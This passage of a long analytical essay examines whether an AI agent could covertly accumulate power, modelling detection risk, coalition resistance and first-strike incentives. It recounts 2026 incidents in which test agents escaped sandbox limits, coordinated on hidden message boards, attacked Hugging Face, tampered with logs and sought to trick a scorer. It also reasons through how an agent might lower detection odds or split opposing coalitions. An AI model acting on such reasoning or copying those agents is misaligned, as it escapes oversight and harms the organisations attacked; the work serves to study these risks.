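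Outside scientists were cautious about how much credit the AI deserved. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University, who thought the work relied at least as much on traditional experiments as on AI. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to separate Claude's contribution from the effect of the company's funding.

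### Who knew it first

Soon after the enzyme announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and edit manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, describes messages and other records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research.

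Mestre suspected that his conversations had helped train the model, though he said he couldn't be sure. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. Mestre raised a similar complaint about the vaults, because he had been using Claude to write software that modelled how such proteins assemble. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its own.

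The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made the same accusation against OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, alleging that the company had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to finish the solution. OpenAI denied this.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes without seeing what went into the models. But even if Anthropic's account is entirely right, the enzyme system wouldn't have given an agent a technology that nobody else had. A company Mestre once advised had filed a patent covering the enzymes in 2023. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he and many others in the field already knew about the systems. People who search the same databases with similar tools tend to find similar things, so an agent that wants an exclusive invention may need data its rivals don't have.

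An AI company could in principle get such data by reading its customers' unpublished work, which would be quicker than thinking or experimenting. Both companies deny having done this, but Anthropic lost a customer over the suspicion alone. Mestre said he was ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models.

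## The risk of detection

Griffin, the scientist in Wells's *The Invisible Man*, thinks invisibility will let him do whatever he likes, but he spends his first day out in London running away from people who notice him even though they can't see him. Dogs smell him and passers-by bump into him. He has to go naked in January because his clothes would show, and some boys follow the muddy prints of his bare feet. Snow would settle on him, rain would give him an outline, and any food he eats stays visible until he has digested it. When he later takes a room at a village inn, he has to wrap his head in bandages, which makes the whole village curious about him.

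Griffin eventually confides in a doctor named Kemp, who has already sent for the police. People lock up their food, trains run with locked doors, and armed men with dogs search the countryside for twenty miles around, though nobody has found a way to see him. After he attacks Kemp, a crowd beats him to death in the street, and his body becomes visible only once he is dead.

Invisibility hides Griffin's appearance but makes his other traces far more noticeable. Londoners who would ignore ordinary muddy footprints notice them when they appear with nobody there. Other capabilities also remove one risk of detection and create another. An AI that runs 1,000 copies of itself doesn't need 1,000 employees who might talk, but the copies have to exchange messages, and messages leave records. The Omegas' AI doesn't need a film crew who might reveal its existence, but people may wonder how a new studio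 can release dozens of series in a month.

### Growth and secrecy

An agent that did nothing would be easy to hide, but it wouldn't gain any power either. Suppose each noticeable action has a chance p of exposing the agent, and the risks are independent, so that the outcome of one action doesn't change the odds for the next. After n actions:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − p)^n

| Risk per action | After 10 actions | After 100 | After 500 |
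|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If each action carries a 1 percent risk of detection, exposure becomes more likely than not after 69 actions. An agent that wanted a 90 percent chance of staying hidden through 500 actions would have to reduce the risk of each to about one in 4,700. If each of the 160,000 copies in the earlier calculation took just one noticeable action, the risk per action would have to be about one in 1.5 million for the same chance of staying hidden.

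Growing more slowly may reduce the risk of exposure each day, but it gives exposure more days in which to happen. Earning $1 billion would take the Omegas 1,000 days of piecework but only ten days of media sales at their peak. If the slow plan has a 0.1 percent risk of exposure each day, its chance of staying hidden is 37 percent. The fast plan would have the same chance if its daily risk were 95 times as high. Whether growing slowly helps therefore depends on how steeply the risk rises with the size of the operation, which an agent would have trouble measuring in advance.

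The Omegas are mostly cautious. In the Nautilus version of the story, they believe that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut them down or steal their code. This fear costs them a lot of money. They limit their income from piecework, and they give up computer games partly because a curious player might take a game's program apart. They stick to animation even after Prometheus has learned to simulate realistic actors. For similar reasons, they avoid the wider software market, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

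The Omegas attract attention anyway. Their media company grows so fast that people speculate about whether its owners have strong AI, and later the whole world notices a boom in new technology. Nobody stops them in Tegmark's telling, but a story isn't evidence of how likely that would be.

### Correlated risks, old records and learning

The risks of separate actions are correlated if they depend on the same thing, such as whether anybody is looking. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a good investigator is watching the agent and would catch any given action 10 percent of the time. Otherwise nobody would catch anything. The average risk per action is 1 percent, but the agent has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden through 100 actions, or even 500. A long plan is therefore much more feasible than it would be if the risks were independent.

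If an investigator started watching the agent halfway through its plan, all its remaining actions would become riskier at once. Correlation between copies can also make detection more likely. If a thousand copies share a bank account, for example, anyone who discovers the account has found a trace of all of them.

The formula also leaves out the risk from past actions. An action that nobody notices at the time may leave a record that somebody reads months later. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a month, and each leaves a record that has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered every month. The agent has a 46 percent chance of staying hidden for one year but only a 5 percent chance for two, because the old records remain while new ones accumulate.

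If this agent stopped acting after its first year, its 120 old records would still give it an 11 percent chance of exposure every month. This risk weakens the argument that a machine could safely wait for decades. Waiting is much safer for an agent that has done very little, or whose records people routinely delete.

An agent might lower its risk of detection by learning which actions attract attention. If the risk starts at 1 percent per action and halves after every 100 actions, the agent has a 14 percent chance of staying hidden after 500 actions, compared with 0.7 percent if the risk stays constant. That chance never falls below 13 percent, however long the agent continues. But the agent can learn from a mistake only if it finds out about it and survives it. The people looking for the agent also learn, and they can share what they know.

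### Noticing, attributing, understanding and acting

Before exposure ends a plan, people usually have to notice that something has happened, attribute it to the right agent, understand what it means and act on it. In the formula, these steps are a single event. The boys notice Griffin's footprints but don't know whose they are. The villagers suspect the bandaged stranger of a burglary but don't understand that he is invisible. Kemp does understand this, and the police act on what he tells them.

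A failure at any of these stages can protect an agent. If people notice 20 percent of its actions and each of the other three stages then succeeds half the time, only 2.5 percent of its actions lead to an informed response.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, went through all these stages in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

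| Date | What people found or did | What they still missed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | How serious this was |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI staff to one of the tests and its message board | Any reason to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline | How much the agents were cooperating |
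| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, which had taken place on 11–13 July | Whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | That its own agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents | The full extent of their activity |

OpenAI noticed the first signs about eight weeks before it made the connection. On 27 June its staff attributed the suspicious activity to the right test, but they didn't think it was serious enough to stop. They acted after the outage, and the repairs happened to wipe the message board. But the people in charge of the response still didn't understand why the board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

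Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged an intrusion, and that its staff recognised that an autonomous system was behind it. They then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Commercial AI services had blocked the company's requests for help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a model on its own computers. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses and removed the intruder without knowing which model was responsible. Defenders can therefore sometimes stop an attack without identifying the attacker, who may then remain free to try again elsewhere.

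OpenAI says it was alerted on 19 July by its agents' activity against its own internal systems, not by their attack on Hugging Face, in which those systems played no part. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face might still have traced them, since its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI computer.

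OpenAI also took time to act after it knew what had happened. It reported shutting down all work with the model family behind most of the attack by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Shutting down an agent also may not remove what it has built. During the attack on OpenAI's own systems, a different model had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain access.

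OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and they weren't running on the tests in question. The claim is plausible, because some agents wrote openly that they were probably exceeding their instructions. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and a monitor may do worse against behaviour that nobody has studied.

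An alert is useful only if someone has time to take it seriously. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the billion agent decisions that Anthropic's monitors analysed in August 2026, it would produce 100,000 false alarms, or more than 3,000 a day. The staff who saw a worrying alert on 27 June and let the test continue made a bad decision, but one that people who receive many alerts could understandably make.

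### What the investigators counted

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, examined the agents' behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message.

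The message board let the agents share discoveries and divide up the work, but it also gave investigators a written record of the agents' actions. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They looked almost entirely at one week, so their figures leave out the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. They didn't assess how far the security breach extended or whether OpenAI had investigated it well.

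Soon afterwards, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the runs took place between 25 and 28 July and involved seven models.

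AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour doesn't include the time between the agents' actions and the discovery. Scientific American reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for watching the test in real time. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and some of its instructions contained mistakes, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything. In some runs, though, they exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

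News of another case took much longer to reach the people affected. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates alone don't show whether the delay was in noticing the intrusion or in reporting it. Companies that are slow to notice need better monitoring, but a duty to report is needed if they notice quickly and keep quiet.

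### Why known cases can't reveal the hidden ones

These incidents are little evidence of how often AI agents in general are detected, because any undetected incidents would be missing from the list. Ten known incidents would mean a total of ten if people detect every incident, probably about 100 if they detect one in ten, and probably about 1,000 if they detect one in 100.

The known cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. The agents in the Hugging Face incident overloaded a service until it failed, then attacked a company that had its own security team. An agent that did neither would have been less likely to become known.

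The number of known cases can also rise because people search harder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Agents may have misbehaved more often that summer, or companies may have started looking for old cases and disclosing them. Probably both happened, but we can't tell from the disclosures alone how much each contributed.

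The AISI tests are more informative because the total number of runs is known. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. This figure is useful for those models on that task with their filters off, but it would be a poor estimate for ordinary use. It also excludes any actions that AISI missed when it reviewed the runs afterward.

Investigators can estimate how many incidents a search has missed by searching twice. Suppose two teams independently examine the same records. The first finds 20 incidents and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's incidents. If it also found two-thirds of all incidents, there were about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain hidden. This works only if the teams' chances of finding an incident are independent. If an agent hid some incidents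 well from both teams, the estimate would be too low.

Outsiders would need a lot of access to do this with AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. OpenAI's own search found rare cases of agents communicating through improvised channels during training. It also found that severe forms of this behaviour had become more common over one training run, which nobody would have known from the attack alone.

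When a search for a secret plan finds nothing, that is some evidence that there is no plan, and the evidence is stronger if the search was more likely to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent is secretly pursuing a plan. If a search that would find such a plan half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If the search would find it only 5 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5 percent.

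One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That worry would be reasonable if agents got better at hiding faster than people got better at detecting them. The repeated disclosures in the summer of 2026 suggest that this hadn't happened yet, at least for many models.

### What the agents were trying to do

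The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they looked for ways to cheat when they couldn't find a legitimate solution. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Nothing in these incidents suggests that an agent was pursuing a long-term plan to gain power.

Most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating but feared that the automatic scorer would reject those answers. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. The scorer didn't actually make the check they were worried about, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break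 things" and was somewhat cautious while it explored what it could do.

Some agents pursued instrumental goals. They stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and information that might help the group. This is a small example of what Bostrom and Omohundro predicted, and it is more worrying than simple cheating. But the agents were doing this for a test that would soon end, and they had no apparent plan for afterwards.

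The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They tampered with some records of their actions, but Greenblatt says they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They mainly tried to deceive the scorer. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how quickly people would catch an agent that was trying to hide from them. Such an agent would presumably take more care over each action, but a plan for lasting power would also require many more actions over a much longer time.

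The agent would also have to worry about its own copies. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. If each of 1,200 copies had an independent 0.1 percent chance of warning a human, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one did. But copies of one model tend to make similar decisions, so their chances of warning a human would be correlated, and the agent might have either very little to fear from them or a great deal.

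## Resistance by rivals, coalitions and governments

People who have noticed an agent and decided to stop it must also be strong enough to do so. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining others who are in the same danger. The crowd that killed Wells's invisible man used the second method.

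The argument assumes that people are roughly equal. Hobbes thought they differ even less in judgement than in strength, because judgement comes from experience, and everyone gains the same amount of experience in the same time. An agent that can copy itself can gain more experience than a person in that time. In one day, the 160,000 copies in the earlier calculation would gather 438 years of experience between them.

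The agent's opponents would therefore need more allies than Hobbes's weakest man did. Hobbes gave no fixed number because it depends on the enemy. He thought an alliance was large enough once the enemy's advantage was no longer obvious enough to tempt him to attack.

### What a coalition needs

An agent's opponents gain little from their numbers unless they agree on what to do. Hobbes warned that people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way, and that "a very few that agree together" can easily defeat them. To act together against an agent, people have to see it as a threat, find something they can attack and turn down its offers.

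People who see the same threat may still fear each other more than the threat. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. One reader in *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that the Soviet Union refused before it had a bomb, because it expected the other members to outvote it. Another reader thought an agreement on AI would be harder still, because a government could publicly support a ban while secretly paying for its own project, which would need only some computers and a few researchers in a basement. The largest training runs now need far more than a basement, so inspectors would have an easier job than he expected, at least until training ended.

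Resistance depends as much on finding the agent as on agreeing to oppose it. Napoleon had an army and a capital, so his enemies knew where to attack. An agent that runs only in its developer's data centre is even easier to find. But if it runs on rented computers in forty countries and owns businesses through proxies who don't know whom they work for, its opponents may be united and still not know what to attack.

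The agent can also try to buy off some members of a coalition against it. Suppose any six of ten countries could together stop the agent. It then only has to keep five of them out of the coalition. It could offer a reward to the first five countries that sign a treaty with it and nothing to the rest. A country that expects five others to sign gains nothing by holding out, so it has a reason to sign early, even if all ten would be better off if nobody signed.

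Such an offer works only if the recipient trusts the agent to keep its promise. In 1805 Prussia stayed out of the war while Napoleon beat Austria and Russia, and he rewarded it with Hanover, which belonged to the British king. The next year he offered Hanover back to Britain, and when Prussia went to war over its grievances, he destroyed its army within weeks. By March 1814 his enemies had learned from this. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace, and he abdicated a month later. Others would believe the first few promises of an agent without Napoleon's record.

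Hobbes also expected allies to fall out once they had won. His remedy was for everyone to give their strength to a single ruler or assembly that could keep them united. If people did this worldwide, they would escape one singleton by creating another, although they would have chosen the second.

### How long opponents have

A coalition takes time to form, and the agent keeps growing while it does. Suppose the agent starts with a millionth of the world's resources, and the ratio of its resources to everyone else's doubles every three months. After t years:

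ratio = 0.000001 × 2^(4t)

share of the world = ratio / (1 + ratio)

After two and a half years, the ratio has doubled 10 times and the agent holds about 0.1 percent. After five years, the ratio has doubled 20 times and the agent holds about half. If people first take the agent seriously when it holds 0.1 percent, they have two and a half years before it holds half. For most of that time it will still look small, since it holds only 6 percent after four years and 21 percent after four and a half.

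The table varies the growth rate. Its last column assumes that opponents take a year to agree and six months to act.

| Ratio doubles every | Agent reaches 0.1% after | Agent reaches half after | Share 18 months after reaching 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 10 months | 20 months | 99.6% |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 6% |
| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years | 0.8% |
| Year | 10 years | 20 years | 0.3% |

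The same 18 months is ample time to respond to the agents that double every six months or more slowly, but far too long for the one that doubles every month. Even the slowest of these rates would be extraordinary. If the Medallion fund could have reinvested everything at 66 percent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, its wealth relative to the rest of the world's would have doubled about every 17 months.

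Opponents could also gain another ten months by noticing an agent that doubles its wealth every three months when it holds a hundredth of a percent of the world's wealth rather than a tenth. But the earlier they look, the more the agent resembles an ordinary success. If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, a tenth of a percent is $500 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest stock-market listing in history. The Chinese version of the article puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, or 0.3 percent of that $500 trillion. Anthropic has many shareholders, so it isn't a single agent with that much to spend, but investors who saw it grow to that size mostly wanted to buy shares in it.

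The model assumes that the agent keeps growing faster than everyone else, which isn't guaranteed. Paul Christiano has described a simpler model in which each party's share of the world's resources need not change. Whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. If everybody reinvests everything at the same rate of return, the world gets richer but each share stays the same, so an agent with a millionth of the world's resources still has a millionth after five years.

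In Christiano's model, an agent can increase its share of the world's wealth by being more patient than others, but only slowly. Suppose everybody earns 5 percent a year, but other people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 2 percent. An agent that saved everything would need nearly five centuries to go from owning a millionth of the world's wealth to owning half. To do it in five years, it would have to earn much better returns than everyone else or take what they have, and either is likely to attract attention.

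Christiano called this model naive and said it doesn't fit history. The most important resource has always been people, and nobody can own the next generation the way an investor owns next year's profits. He thought machine intelligence might bring the world closer to the model, since somebody would own the machines that did the work. A lead that an agent gained during this change might then last a very long time.

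### Changing the rules

Opponents can sometimes limit an agent without matching its strength, because much of what it owns depends on rules that other people maintain. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that made trillions of dollars just by trading shares. One reader replied that the world would permanently close the electronic markets before it let a single trader dominate them. Buyers would then have to turn up in person, prove they were human and sign on paper, the reader suggested.

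Exchanges have done milder versions of this. By January 1980, the Hunt brothers of Texas had bought so much silver that its price reached about $50 an ounce. The New York exchange where they traded first limited how much silver anyone could hold, then accepted purchases only from traders closing out their bets. By late March silver was below $11, and the Hunts couldn't pay what they owed. They had plenty of money when the rules changed, but their plan depended on continuing to buy.

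An agent is most exposed to this sort of resistance while its wealth consists of claims such as shares, bank balances and contracts. It is less exposed once it controls things that work whatever the law says, such as robots and power stations. Another reader therefore worried more about an AI that ran ships, trains and lorries than about one that traded shares. Closing the ports would empty the shops, which is more serious than the harm to pension funds from closing the share market.

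Before the rules change, someone also has to notice that one trader is behind the purchases. The Hunts were easy to notice because they were famous, but an agent that bought through ten thousand proxies might look like a general rise in demand, and exchanges don't close in response to that. The agent might also sell enough before the rules change to buy assets that are harder to take away. The threat of rule changes therefore probably limits how much an agent can gain openly in any one market, but not its total gains.

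### Whether people would shut it down

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts that people would take such steps even against a superintelligence they knew about. In a 2023 thought experiment, he supposed that one was loose on the internet, gathering money and hiring people, and that everybody knew it. He assumed that it had no new technology and could not improve itself, to show how little it would need.

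Mowshowitz expects people to argue over whether to shut the agent down, since some would see nothing to worry about. The agent would have arranged for many companies to make money from it, and it would use its wealth and skill to influence the debate. Even if almost everyone agreed to shut it down, he thinks they would fail, because there would be no central computer to switch off and they would have to chase copies from one machine to the next.

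He therefore claims that people wouldn't agree to act, and that by the time they did, it would be too late. The first claim is about politics, and the events of 2026 bear on it directly.

### What companies did in 2026

The developers were the first to act. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. OpenAI paused again in September, after another model got limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training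 on 1 October.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the delay was at least six weeks and no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

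These decisions are good evidence that people with money at stake will sometimes slow down. But the pauses were short, and in the growth model, freezing an agent for six weeks delays the day it reaches half the world's resources by only six weeks. UA.News also notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, so its progress didn't stop. A pause helps more if people use it to prepare. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

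The companies also showed signs of forming a coalition. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories, which rarely agree on anything, all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one. A company that slows down alone loses ground and may not make anyone safer. Fudan University describes a proposal meant to solve this problem, in which leading laboratories in several countries would pause together, but only if each could verify what the others were doing.

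On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, and argued that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down can't know whether others are too. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't name anyone to check the limits or set a penalty for breaking them.

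Even an agreement to slow down that nobody can enforce may be illegal. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to settle the matter by passing a law that would let public agencies or licensed inspectors block the training or release of a dangerous model. Neither he nor OpenAI proposes to stop development altogether.

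Some people also distrust those who warn about AI. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI in public. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has rejected the call for a slowdown. The dispute looks a lot like the one Mowshowitz predicted, and it took place without an AI directing it.

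### What governments did

The American government moved more slowly and asked for less. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document in which the signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. On 3 December they met officials to set dates. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In the four months between the signing and the January deadline, an agent's ratio would grow two and a half times if it doubled every three months.

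The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has powers that the accord lacks. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of its investigation into AI companies came one day after the accord was signed. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about their safety incidents, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before. These cases could end in penalties or new obligations, but they concern what the companies have already done to consumers, and a court may take years to decide them.

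Governments were slow to act even though the public was concerned. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. President Trump still resisted a slowdown, arguing that the technology was vital to the national interest. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written that June, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

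The events of 2026 give Mowshowitz's first claim some support. People argued and kept investing, and Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced its delay. But he was describing a superintelligence that everyone knew to be out of control, and nobody faced one in 2026. He also wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed once they heard how long OpenAI's agents had shared a message board, so a plainer threat might have produced a faster response.

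The pauses show that people can stop an AI early, but they are almost no evidence against Mowshowitz's second claim, that stopping one late is hopeless. The developers still controlled the systems they paused. OpenAI could pause its models by no longer running them on computers it controlled, and even then it overlooked one version for several days after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has yet had to switch off an AI that pays for its own computers in several countries and has customers who want to keep it.

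### Rival agents

People may not have to resist alone, since other machines might be about as capable as the agent. If such rivals exist, they can fight back, and the agent's advantage is no longer unmatched. Mowshowitz thinks his whole scenario depends on whether the agent can prevent such rivals from emerging, and respondents to his poll doubted that step most.

Rivals make it much harder for one agent to dominate, but they don't necessarily protect anyone else. Suppose ten agents each start with a millionth of the world's resources, and the ratio of each one's resources to humanity's doubles every three months. After five years, no agent is ahead of the others, but each has about 9 percent of the world's resources, roughly as much as all of humanity has.

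Such a balance would also be delicate. If two agents started with equal ratios, and one's doubled every three months and the other's every four, the first ratio would be 32 times the second after five years. The slower agents would have good reason to form a coalition against the fastest early, perhaps including people. They might instead leave people out and divide the world between them, as the great powers of 1814 did with several smaller states after beating Napoleon.

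### The incentive to strike first

Hobbes thought mutual fear would push rivals to attack even if they wanted only safety. Nobody can be sure of the others' intentions, so the most reasonable way to be safe is to overpower anyone who might become a danger before they can act, which he called anticipation.

Agents that could live for a very long time would feel this pressure more strongly. Suppose an agent has one rival, which has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying it each year. If the agent strikes first, it has an 80 percent chance of removing the danger for good and a 20 percent chance of being destroyed. A human ruler with 40 years to live faces a total risk of about 4 percent from the rival, so he does better not to attack. Over 1,000 years the risk is 63 percent, so an agent that cared only about surviving that long would attack. Attacking becomes the safer choice when the agent wants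 to survive for more than about 223 years.

The result depends on the danger staying the same for centuries. If it is 0.1 percent a year for the first century and halves in each century after that, perhaps because the two agents learn to check on each other, the total risk never exceeds about 18 percent, and striking first is the worse choice. The result also depends on the strike removing the danger for good. If new rivals could appear afterwards, the agent would have to keep fighting or prevent anyone from building another.

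A rival can discourage a first strike by making sure it could retaliate. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines for this reason, and a machine could keep copies of itself in places its enemies don't know about. But an agent preparing an attack would also want hidden copies, so a rival that discovered them might become more frightened. The same is true between people and machines. The best time to stop an agent is while it is weak, and an agent that knows this has a reason to hide its strength or strike before a coalition can form.

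## Damage to what the agent depends on

An agent that beats everyone who resists it may win much less than it expected. Many of the Spaniards who conquered Mexico gained the right to collect tribute and labour from particular towns. Over the next hundred years, epidemics and overwork killed most of the people in those towns, so the rights lost most of their value.

Shares and other claims also lose their value if the people they depend on can no longer work or buy. An agent that seized a supermarket chain and ruined its customers would own stores full of food that would spoil because those customers could not buy it.

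A machine also depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. So even an agent that cares nothing for people has a selfish reason not to harm them too much. That reason is stronger the more it needs them and the longer it expects to need them.

### Why a bandit might settle down

In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits. The economist Mancur Olson came to this subject by wondering why most of those people apparently preferred a warlord who stayed and kept taxing them to bandits who robbed them and left.

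Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained this by the thieves' incentives. When roving bandits compete to steal, none gains by leaving anything behind, so people have little reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out can take from the same people every year. He does better if he takes only part of what they make, because they will then make more. He may also pay for public order or roads if they raise his tax income. Olson called the bandit's stake in his subjects' output an "encompassing interest."

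The more of the economy an agent owns, the more it loses when its thefts damage the economy. Suppose a theft brings an agent $1 million and does $100 million of damage. An agent that owns a thousandth of the economy bears $100,000 of the damage and still profits. One that owns a twentieth bears $5 million and ends up worse off. By this reasoning, an agent has most to gain from destructive theft while its stake is still small.

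An encompassing interest doesn't make a ruler generous. If a tax at rate t reduces output from 1 to 1 − t, then:

revenue = t × (1 − t)

A 25 percent tax raises 19 percent of what the country could produce untaxed, a 50 percent tax raises 25 percent, and a 75 percent tax raises 19 percent. A selfish ruler therefore chooses 50 percent, which halves the country's output and leaves its people with a quarter of what they could have produced. He will build a road only if it raises output by at least twice its cost, since he gets only half the gain. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is apt, but ranchers also slaughter their cattle, so the ruler's interest in protecting his people may not last.

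Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. A ruler with a lot to lose may also keep his subjects poor and unfree because he fears that a richer and freer society would overthrow him. A machine could have a similar reason to keep people poor. People with more computers and factories would produce more for it to tax, but they could also build a rival.

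### Thompson's four cases

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligent machine that gives no weight to human welfare. The machine's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks when the machine would buy the zinc and when it would steal it. He starts with a case where people are in a strong position, then weakens their position in each later case.

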